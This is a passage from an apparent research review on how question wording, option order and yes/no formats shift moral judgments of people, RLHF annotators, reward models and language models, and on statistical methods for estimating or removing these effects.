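The network's inputs were a maze and a set of rewards. To learn a framing effect, it would also need the wording as an input. Even then, the method assumes that a person has the same bias in similar tasks, but framing effects can change size and even direction between similar questions. The assumption that people are nearly optimal is doubtful wherever a new wording reverses the majority judgment. Knowing people's goals would require moral questions with agreed answers, which tend to be easy questions where the wording has little visible effect.

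In 2022, Laidlaw and Dragan instead modeled people as choosing whole policies. They tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together. The usual Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing, even though the researchers gave it the goal of the game. After less than three minutes of data on each player, their own model did nearly as well as one trained on many earlier recordings.

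They argue that a model cannot infer a goal from behaviour if it cannot explain behaviour when the goal is known. That seems right, but a model that can explain behaviour when the goal is known may still fail to infer the goal. The experiments tested prediction and cooperation, not the inference of values, and a model can predict someone's repeated choice without distinguishing a preference from a habit.

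For moral questionnaires, the model would mainly reduce overcounting, because ten similar answers from one respondent would not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. But if a question's wording pushed thousands of respondents in the same direction, then under the model their agreement could only be a shared value or a very unlikely coincidence.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

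*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows a limit to what better methods and more data can reveal about a person's values. It describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents their values, and a planner, which includes all their biases and turns those values into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even knowing what a person would do in every situation would not rule out any values.

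The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the observed behaviour whatever the person valued. The philosophers' 79% and 32% therefore fit many more explanations than those that differ over which wording pushes the answers. Philosophers might be making no mistake and value the same outcome differently when the words change. They might also have a *v* of −0.29 and consistently choose against their values, with the same push from the wording as before. Both explanations predict exactly the same answers as a *v* of 0.29 with normal planning.

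Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. In one of the shortest programs, people value whatever they do, so nothing they do counts as a mistake. Reversing both the reward function and the planner makes a program hardly any longer. An explanation that people would find reasonable needs a lot of detail, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. They acknowledge that this last claim is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

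They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which say what counts as a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. For framing, an obvious one is invariance, the assumption that values don't change with the wording. Invariance alone doesn't determine *v*. The learner must also assume, for example, that the two wordings shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, or that some third wording is neutral.

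A designer could ask people which of their answers they regard as mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these judgments vary too. They cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. The designer would therefore have to check these follow-up questions for the same effects as the original ones.

### Newer work and the missing test

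Researchers have continued to study biased feedback, but mostly other kinds of bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines reward models, which developers train to predict which of two responses people prefer. These models learn to rely on surface cues that predict the preferred response in the training data. A wording that consistently pushed answers in one direction could become such a cue, and the model would still pass any test on data with the same bias.

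*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) comes closest to testing framing, with a small survey. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average difference unless those two changed their ratings enormously.

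Even a much larger survey of this kind would measure only the shift in people's ratings. None of this newer work directly tests how moral framing affects the values a system learns. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same learner on people's answers to the same moral questions, one copy for each wording, and comparing their recommendations in cases neither has seen. A third copy, trained on a new sample of people's answers to the first wording, would show how much the recommendations differ by chance.

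## Human feedback data and trained models

Nobody has run such an experiment yet, so the closest evidence comes from existing data and models. Researchers have looked for presentation effects in people's feedback on chatbot responses and in chatbots' own moral judgments.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

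The Bradley–Terry formula, which the kidney studies also used, converts the scores into choice probabilities. Here it is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with β = 1 and *v* equal to the difference between the two responses' scores. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

How a presentation effect changes a reward model's scores depends on whether the model's input includes the cause of the effect. The input usually doesn't include which response was on the left of the annotator's screen. If the sides are random, a bias of 0.5 towards the left-hand response only reduces an estimated score difference of 1 to about 0.94.

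But the reward model does take the prompt as input. Suppose users ask which of two rescue programmes to choose. Annotators might prefer responses that recommend the sure programme when the prompt mentions survivors, and responses that recommend the gamble when the prompt mentions deaths. The reward model can learn both patterns, and the chatbot may then give opposite advice about the same programmes. Collecting equal numbers of prompts with each wording would not average out this effect.

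Some reward models read the two responses together, so they can have order effects of their own. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the responses changed one model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 75.8 to 29.6. The benchmark does not test moral judgment, but a reward model like this could add an order effect that was not in the annotators' choices.

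### Inconsistent ratings of the same content

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical response to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The wording was the same each time, so these cases are evidence of instability but not of a framing effect.

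The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent:

| Subject of the prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
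| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two prompts about the app, but the average rating barely changed because increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Random noise could produce this result. About as many people gave very different ratings to the two reactor prompts, but the average rating fell by 15 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, given that 91 people rated both prompts.

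This is the best evidence of a directional shift in the feedback data, but it comes from one pair of prompts, which may not be equivalent. The first asks how to raise a reactor's reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some people may reasonably have thought the first sounded more like sabotage. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, as the paper acknowledges.

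The same paper's survey of 15 people found an average shift of 17.7 points, but it adds little because its figures are hard to reconcile. Its examples also include the app prompts, which produced a shift of only 1.1 points among 90 people in PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues also describe inconsistency as "directionally biased", because the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. In small simulated panels, excluding the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, these results compare different people, so they don't show that any feature of the presentation pushes answers in one direction.

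Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones would therefore count as inconsistent. Excluding such people could discard sound ratings along with noisy ones.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions could be another source of directional error. If they affect many annotators in the same way, they could bias the learned reward even when the annotators answer independently. The paper proposes ways to check for this effect but does not measure it.

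### Annotators who don't notice a swapped answer

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's answer and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 people comparing chatbot responses. On a fifth of the trials, Wu used the next page to present the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

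Some may have noticed without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. But even if nobody had noticed, the original choices could still have been sincere. The experiment shows that people may defend an answer they did not give, so asking annotators to review or explain their answers is a weak safeguard. Wu swapped answers regardless of their content, so the experiment provides no evidence of a directional shift.

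Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a public set of comparisons after reversing some of the choices at random. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model took 33%. Accuracy at predicting choices changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of choices were reversed.

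The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this. If one response deserves a score 2 points higher, 88% of annotators should choose it. Reversing 20% of the choices at random lowers that to about 73%, which implies a difference of about 1 point, half the true value. The better response still scores higher. A frame offset is more dangerous because it can change which response scores higher.

Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal by reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps in score, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is concerning because presentation also tends to change close verdicts more than clear ones. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of framing, because Wu reversed all the close comparisons, whereas a frame pushes some of them further in the direction they would have gone anyway.

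### Preferences for inaction and for "no"

Researchers can give trained models the same question in many forms and compare their answers with people's. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) began with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen of the 22 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced.

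In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 participants, found the same preference and a bias towards answering "no". A third, with 491 participants, found both in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of the second bias. Someone is on an important call, and their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, then contradict that answer by also answering no when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

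In the Reddit dilemmas, switching between such questions changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by an average of between 9.8 and 33.7 points. If the answers were evenly balanced around 50%, the largest gap would be a shift of about 1.4 in log-odds, slightly more than the 1.24 that Rachev and colleagues found in people when they reworded the disease problem.

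The preference for inaction is harder to call an error. A model that answers "no" to both questions must be wrong at least once, whatever the right answer is, but consistently advising against intervention involves no contradiction. Many philosophers also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

But that principle doesn't explain all the results. 404 Media reports that when the altruistic option required action, such as quitting a job, the models chose it about half the time. When it required only carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25% of the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

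The finding that people lack a "no" bias may also depend on the type of question. In the experiments on forbidding and allowing, people tended to say "no" to both forms of the question, probably because of the verbs' connotations. In models, a "no" bias could come from the word "no", its position among the options, or the verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these possible causes in a crossed test.

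### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman could pay for his daughter's surgery by robbing a store. The proposal was that he should rob it in some prompts and that he should not in others. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, two Claude 4.5 models and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

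If a model must either agree or disagree and its view doesn't depend on the wording, its rates of agreement with the two proposals should add up to 100%. The table gives the average for each group of models.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

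The small models usually rejected both proposals, much as Cheung and colleagues' models tended to say "no" to both questions. The four Chinese models leaned slightly towards accepting both. The difference is tentative because that group is so small, but it suggests that no single frame offset would suit every model.

The models seem unlikely to have rejected both proposals on the reasonable ground that an act was permissible but not required, since human coders found that position in only one of 198 responses. The coders also found that 13% of all responses, and 32% of those from the small models, gave reasons that contradicted the model's own decision. Some of the apparent change in moral views may therefore have come from models mishandling the agree-or-disagree format, particularly because they had to state a decision before giving reasons.

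The US group's apparent support also changed more in some individual dilemmas than it did on average. Its apparent support for the robbery was 40% when models judged the proposal that the repairman should do it, and 98% when they judged the proposal that he should not. Models within the group differed too. Elkins and Chun found that the largest gap in apparent support across four phrasings averaged 71 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 for GPT-5.1. The gap was 20 points for a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 47 for the version that does not. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people's answers would have changed less.

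### Reordered options

Models can also change their answers when only the labels or order of the options change. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed the models' responses. They conclude that such biases undermine earlier claims about models' moral preferences.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The models were GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and all answered without reasoning first. The violations concerned seven principles, including loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity, which made six sets of comparisons for each model and 30 in all. In 26 sets, reversing the order of the options changed either the ranking of the principles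 or whether the answers fitted any ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets.

A ranking counts as changed even if only two nearly tied principles swap places, so the figure of 26 out of 30 may make the typical change sound larger than it was. But some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, the principle whose violation ranked worst in one order came second from last in the other.

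Averaging the answers over both orders and all severity levels gave four of the models tidy and very similar rankings, but these matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Counterbalancing can therefore produce an average that looks like a stable set of values even when the model's answers never follow it.

### The same dilemma told differently

To tell a presentation effect from ordinary inconsistency, researchers need to know how often a model changes its verdict when given the same prompt again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which are a generation older than most of the models in Elkins and Chun's study.

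When given the same post again, the models changed their verdicts 4% to 13% of the time. Small edits, such as to the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the point of view changed and 3.9% when the post was the same.

The new point of view tended to move verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming everybody or nobody. This shift is systematic but may not be an error, because a first-person account may be self-serving and a reader can reasonably treat it differently from a neutral report. The retold versions also left out the forum's vocabulary, so perspective was not the only thing that changed.

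Other additions gave the models a reason to change their verdicts. Verdicts that the narrator alone was at fault became 4.3 percentage points more common when the narrator mentioned that most people disapproved, and 1.9 points more common when the narrator denied having done anything wrong.

Changes to the instructions had larger effects than most changes to the story. In a smaller sample of unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions altogether, 55% of verdicts changed.

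Across these tests, the model cleared a narrator it had previously blamed in 1,715 cases and did the reverse in 395. The sampling may have exaggerated this imbalance. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from four types of verdict, although more than half of the models' usual verdicts blamed only the other person. The sample therefore had unusually many verdicts blaming the narrator, some of which might have changed on a second attempt anyway. Another model also had to infer verdicts from the free-form answers, many of which did not clearly blame anyone.

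Four models that reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. So the improvement that Elkins and Chun saw in Grok may not extend to other models or other kinds of change.

### Changes that ought to matter

A good moral judge should ignore some changes to a dilemma and respond to others. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added morally relevant details to 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the good consequences, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with members of the decision-maker's family. They tested 22 models, from older open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

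Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas moved in the same direction. But people responded most to family ties (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and least to consequences (8.3), while most models responded most to consequences.

Not all of these shifts are bias. Many people think they have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers, and a value learner that corrected for the difference would discard part of their morality. The shift caused by adding detail about consequences is closer to a pure framing effect when the detail only states what a reader could already infer.

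Models that agreed most with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to added details as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human majority on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, an older open model, on 35%. Yet when the researchers added consequences or suffering, OpenHermes's pattern of changes across dilemmas was closer to the human pattern than GPT-4o mini's was. Each comparison used at most 20 dilemmas, so these differences between models are uncertain. Still, testing a model on only one version of each dilemma clearly misses important information about how its judgments respond to added details.

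### Where the models' biases come from

A model's bias is poor evidence that people's verdicts contained the same bias. Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and are then trained further, or fine-tuned, to be useful chatbots. A bias could enter at either stage, including through developers' choices unrelated to anyone's verdict on a dilemma.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the preferences for inaction and "no" came from. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. They conclude that chatbot training probably caused the biases. Centaur's results also suggest that training on people's own answers does not necessarily produce them.

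Human feedback could still be the cause. Annotators who judge chatbots' responses might prefer cautious advice, even if they would not follow it themselves. The chatbot would then learn a stronger preference for inaction than the annotators show in their own verdicts. As Maier told Dolan, asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases.

A test on one family of models can't establish the cause for all of them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general, finding that pretraining is their main source and that random variation in training has only a small effect. Both findings could be correct, because different biases may have different origins. For example, a model could learn sensitivity to loss-or-gain framing from human text and a habit of saying "no" from fine-tuning.

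The habit extends beyond moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing neutral A-or-B questions into yes-or-no questions increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The paper notes that these models were already a generation old. A habit this general more likely comes from how models handle questions than from what people believe about right and wrong.

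To find out whether a model's moral bias came from human feedback, researchers would have to use the same reworded questions to test the annotators, the reward model trained on their choices, and the chatbot before and after it was trained with that reward model. If the annotators showed the bias first and the later stages reproduced it, their feedback would be a likely cause. If the bias first appeared in the reward model or the chatbot, correcting the annotators' answers would not remove it.

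## Tests of ways to remove or model the shifts

A designer may be able to cancel a bias without knowing its cause, by counterbalancing the versions of a question and averaging the answers. More ambitious methods estimate the effect of the presentation or try to change the process that produces the answers.

### What an average measures

Among the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, 79% gambled when the wording described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved. The average of these percentages is 55.5%, but fitting a frame offset, which uses the midpoint of their log-odds, gives 57%. The results differ because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage less when it is further from 50%. Starting at 57%, a shift of 1.04 in log-odds towards the gamble adds 22 points, while an equal shift away from it removes 25, so the average falls below 57%.

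*OSCAR* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, gives a formula for this loss. When two options are almost equally good, leaving position out of the model multiplies the estimated difference in log-odds by 1 − D², where D is the difference that position alone makes to the choice rate. For the philosophers, a push of 1.04 in log-odds either way would turn an even split into 74% or 26%. D is then 0.48 and the factor is 0.77, which explains why a learner would infer 0.22 from the average instead of the midpoint of 0.29. In *OSCAR*'s simulation, a judge's estimated sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4, but stayed at 1 when the model included a term for position.

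Averaging also distorts comparisons among several options, because it shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones. Suppose a judge's values place three rescue plans one unit of log-odds apart, and coming first on the page adds 2. Averaged over both orders, the judge prefers each plan to the next by 0.45 and the best plan to the worst by 1.05. No set of scores can produce both gaps, because two steps of 0.45 add up to only 0.90. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that this problem arises generally when the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to averaged answers.

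The average may not be anyone's value either. Suppose that 32% of the philosophers always gamble, 21% never do, and 47% follow the wording. Averaging counts half of the last group as gamblers, which gives the 55.5% (32 + 23.5). Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that this pulls the result towards one half. In a referendum that needed a 60% majority, alternating between two ballot wordings could defeat a proposal that 60% of the voters with settled views supported.

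When a model's answers average out to an even split over both orders of a question, the model is sometimes indifferent between the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, labelled A and B, in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" both times when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that "always pick A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Across a wide range of models, averaging over both orders gave scores that predicted other choices better.

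The same answers could also come from a constant bias towards "A" that determines the answer whenever the preference is weaker than the bias. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000, and the average would still be a tie. So averaging is enough for a designer who only needs to detect strong preferences, but it can miss mild ones.

### Setting aside the people who follow the frame

The economists Goldin and Reck propose a way to find out the preferences of people whose choices do not depend on the frame. Each person needs to answer only once, so nobody can adjust a second answer to match the first. Like Demaree-Cotton, they reason that someone who answers against the wording's influence would give the same answer under either wording.

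| Philosophers | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble under both wordings | 32% | Gambled under the lives-saved wording |
| Choose the sure programme under both | 21% | Chose it under the deaths wording |
| Follow the wording | 47% | Everyone else |

Of the 53% whose choice is fixed, 60% favour the risk (32 / 53). The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The wording does not change which programme a person really prefers.
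- Chance decides who sees which wording.
- Anyone who would choose the same programme under both wordings really prefers it.
- The wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Random assignment satisfies the second assumption. The first becomes doubtful if readers learn something from the wording, for instance by taking "200" to mean "at least 200". The third fails if some other bias acts under both wordings. For example, if all the philosophers had just read a case that made gambling look attractive, some might choose the gamble under both wordings for that reason alone.

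The fourth assumption matters less for the direction of the result. If some people defy the frame, the formula wrongly counts half of them as firm gamblers and half as firm opponents, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. For example, if 10% of the philosophers defy it, then 22% must always gamble, 11% never gamble and 57% follow the frame to produce the same percentages. Two-thirds of those with fixed choices would then favour the risk, so the original estimate of 60% would be too low.

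Random noise is a more serious problem, because the method assumes that each person would always answer a given wording the same way. If every philosopher had a 79% chance of gambling under one wording and a 32% chance under the other, nobody would have a fixed choice, and the group described by the 60% figure would not exist. Researchers could rule this out only by asking each person both versions repeatedly.

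Even if all four assumptions hold, the answers are no evidence of which programme the 47% prefer. The share of philosophers who favour the risky programme could be anywhere from 32%, if all of the 47% favour the sure one, to 79%, if none of them do. Without the assumption that everyone moves in the same direction, the range widens to between 11% and 100%.

If some people defy the frame, the majority can be wrong under both wordings. In DeKay's experiment, 23.8% of people gambled under the standard gain wording and 47.5% under the loss wording. If a large group defied the frame, as many as 71% could really prefer the gamble. This case is extreme, but it shows how much estimates of people's true preferences depend on assuming that the frame shifts everyone in the same direction.

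Goldin and Reck tested their approach on records from a firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Participation was 49% when employees had to opt in and 86% when they had to opt out. By the same calculation, 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 78% of those preferred to enrol.

To estimate how many of the employees who followed the default wanted to enrol, the study compared groups of employees by pay, age, sex and race. Groups less affected by the default were also keener to enrol, so we can't assume that employees who followed the default wanted the same thing as those who didn't. If people of the same pay, age, sex and race have similar preferences whether or not they follow the default, about 71% of those who followed it wanted to enrol. The figure is 56% under a different model, in which people accept the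 default when little is at stake for them, and the data aren't enough to determine which model is right.

The groups that seemed least keen to enrol were also the least likely to stay at the firm for two years. This supports the estimates, because employees who left sooner lost the firm's contributions. Nobody has comparable evidence of what people really want in the disease problem.

Another way to learn about the people who follow a frame is to reduce its influence without changing anyone's preferences. Those who became consistent would then reveal what they had wanted all along. Goldin and Reck suggest varying time pressure, or having people memorise a ten-digit number while they decide. Asking people to reflect, which seems the obvious method for moral questions, met neither condition in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. It left the framing effect unchanged and made verdicts on Push harsher.

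### A term for position

A designer who wants to use everybody's answers can add the effect of presentation to the likelihood. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver did this for the order of two options in the Bradley–Terry model. The idea resembles home advantage in sport, where a team's chance of winning depends on the strength of both teams and on whose ground they play. If option *i* has score *s*ᵢ and option *j* has score *s*ⱼ, the log-odds of choosing *i* are

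*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* when *i* comes first, and *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* when it comes second.

The term *b* is a frame offset for position. If *i* always comes first and these are the only two options, no amount of data can separate *b* from the difference in scores. Showing the pair in both orders separates them, and adding a third option can too. Suppose people compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named option always shown first. The score differences cancel around the loop, so the three log-odds add up to 3*b*. Cai and colleagues give the general condition that a set of comparisons must meet, and a designer can check it before collecting answers.

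Their method, DIAL, estimates a separate *b* for each of several language models that judge pairs of responses. It then uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the models' combined scores towards human preferences. They tested it on more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models across three public benchmarks of chatbot responses. On data where nearly every pair appeared in the same order, a pooled Bradley–Terry model that did not account for position predicted human choices much worse than before. DIAL remained stable even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

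However, DIAL has no position term for the human comparisons. It removes order effects from the models' answers and treats people's answers as the target, so a bias that people share would remain. Adding a position term for people is easy enough, and *DSArena* (2026) includes one when it ranks language models by users' choices between data analyses.

Position is also unusually convenient to model. If being first helps an option by some amount, swapping the two options gives the other one exactly the same help, so the midpoint between the orders is free of the effect. Wording has no such built-in symmetry, so a designer who fits +*m* and −*m* has to assume that the two shifts are equal and opposite.

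### Carry-over from earlier cases

The term *b* covers only an option's position on the page, so it leaves out the effect of cases the respondent read earlier. Adding a single term for "came later" would not be enough, because the effect of an earlier case depends on both cases, as it did with Switch and Push.

To represent such effects, a model needs a separate term for the effect of each case on each case that can follow it. Twenty cases make 380 ordered pairs, so a designer would have to estimate 380 offsets instead of one, or find a theory that predicts most of them. The attention theory could help, since it predicts that judging Push first will lower ratings of Switch but not of PosPush.

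Statisticians who design tournaments treat the two problems separately. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) discusses how to arrange home and away games and, as another property of the schedule, how to equalise carry-over from one game to the next. A questionnaire can use the same idea. With four cases, four sequences are enough for each case to come immediately after each of the others exactly once:

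- 1, 2, 4, 3
- 2, 3, 1, 4
- 3, 4, 2, 1
- 4, 1, 3, 2

If a quarter of respondents see each sequence, no case is favoured by always following the same one. This balances only the effect of the immediately preceding case. People in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment often kept an initial "no" through five cases, so the first case can affect answers well beyond the second. Asking each person about a single case removes carry-over but requires many more people.

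### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

A model's "no" answer can come from the word itself, its position or the verdict it expresses. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang varied these factors independently. The experiment used 20 established dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some models were tested at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers, each in a new conversation so that no answer could influence the next.

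The basic unit is a pair of questions about the same decision, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Let *p*₊ be the chance that the model endorses the act when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the chance when "no" does. Huang combines them in two ways:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The symmetric part, *z*, estimates the model's view of the act, and the antisymmetric part, *b*, measures the effect of the answer format. Suppose a model endorses the act 40% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes", and 70% of the time when it means answering "no". Then *z* is 0.1, a slight leaning towards the act, and *b* is −0.3, a considerable bias against "yes".

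A preference for one answer could come from the word itself or from its position in the prompt. Huang therefore put "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Reversing the order reverses the effect of position but not the effect of the word, so comparing the two orders separates the effects.

This doesn't separate a pull towards the word "yes" from a pull towards affirming the statement in the question, because "yes" always affirms it. In further prompts, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, letting "A" stand for the affirmative answer in some and the negative answer in others. Huang uses "verdict attachment" to mean any tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes that remains after balancing the labels and their positions. The table gives three configurations. Positive figures mean a pull towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict,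 and 1 is the largest possible pull.

| Model | Yes/no contrast | Due to the word | Due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had by far the worst result on the ordinary yes/no check, but almost all of its bias came from the word "no" and the last position. Luna would have passed that check, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. On an evenly balanced dilemma, that corresponds to endorsing an act 71% of the time when endorsing it means agreeing with the question, and 29% when it means disagreeing.

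A yes/no check could miss this if a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancelled each other out. Or Luna's bias may appear only with neutral labels. Huang tried several kinds of label, including numbers and symbols, and found the bias with all of them, at every level of reasoning. The bias is therefore not specific to the letters A and B, but these results can't show that it also occurs when the answers are "yes" and "no".

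Luna's figure is quite uncertain despite the number of answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.58. Some models refused to answer two of the dilemmas, so the main results are based on the other 18. More answers to the same dilemmas would not make it safer to generalise to new ones.

### Bias that easy cases hide

A small average bias may mean only that the dilemmas were easy for the model. To allow for this, Huang first measured each model's view of a dilemma, θ, without any binary question. The model rated the act and its alternative on several numerical scales, and θ is the difference between the two average ratings, from −1 to 1. The following formula then links that view to the binary answers:

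*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, *m* is how far the format shifts the model's view, and *s* is how gradually its answers change from one side to the other. This is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with a frame offset, with θ in place of *v* and 1/*s* in place of β.

If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, the model endorses the act in a balanced dilemma, where θ is 0, 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. When θ is 0.8, the rates are 99% and 95%. The same susceptibility therefore produces a gap of 46 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

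The fit showed that models with small average biases can differ greatly. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the yes/no wording had almost no effect on it (*m* = −0.03). It did favour the affirmative verdict by 0.22 with neutral labels. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and according to the fit, its average was small because a pull towards "no" opposed a pull towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so sharply from one verdict to the other that the data could not determine *m* well.

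Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's yes/no contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning level tested. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word. A designer can't assume that a model reasons when asked to, since Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers at the low reasoning setting.

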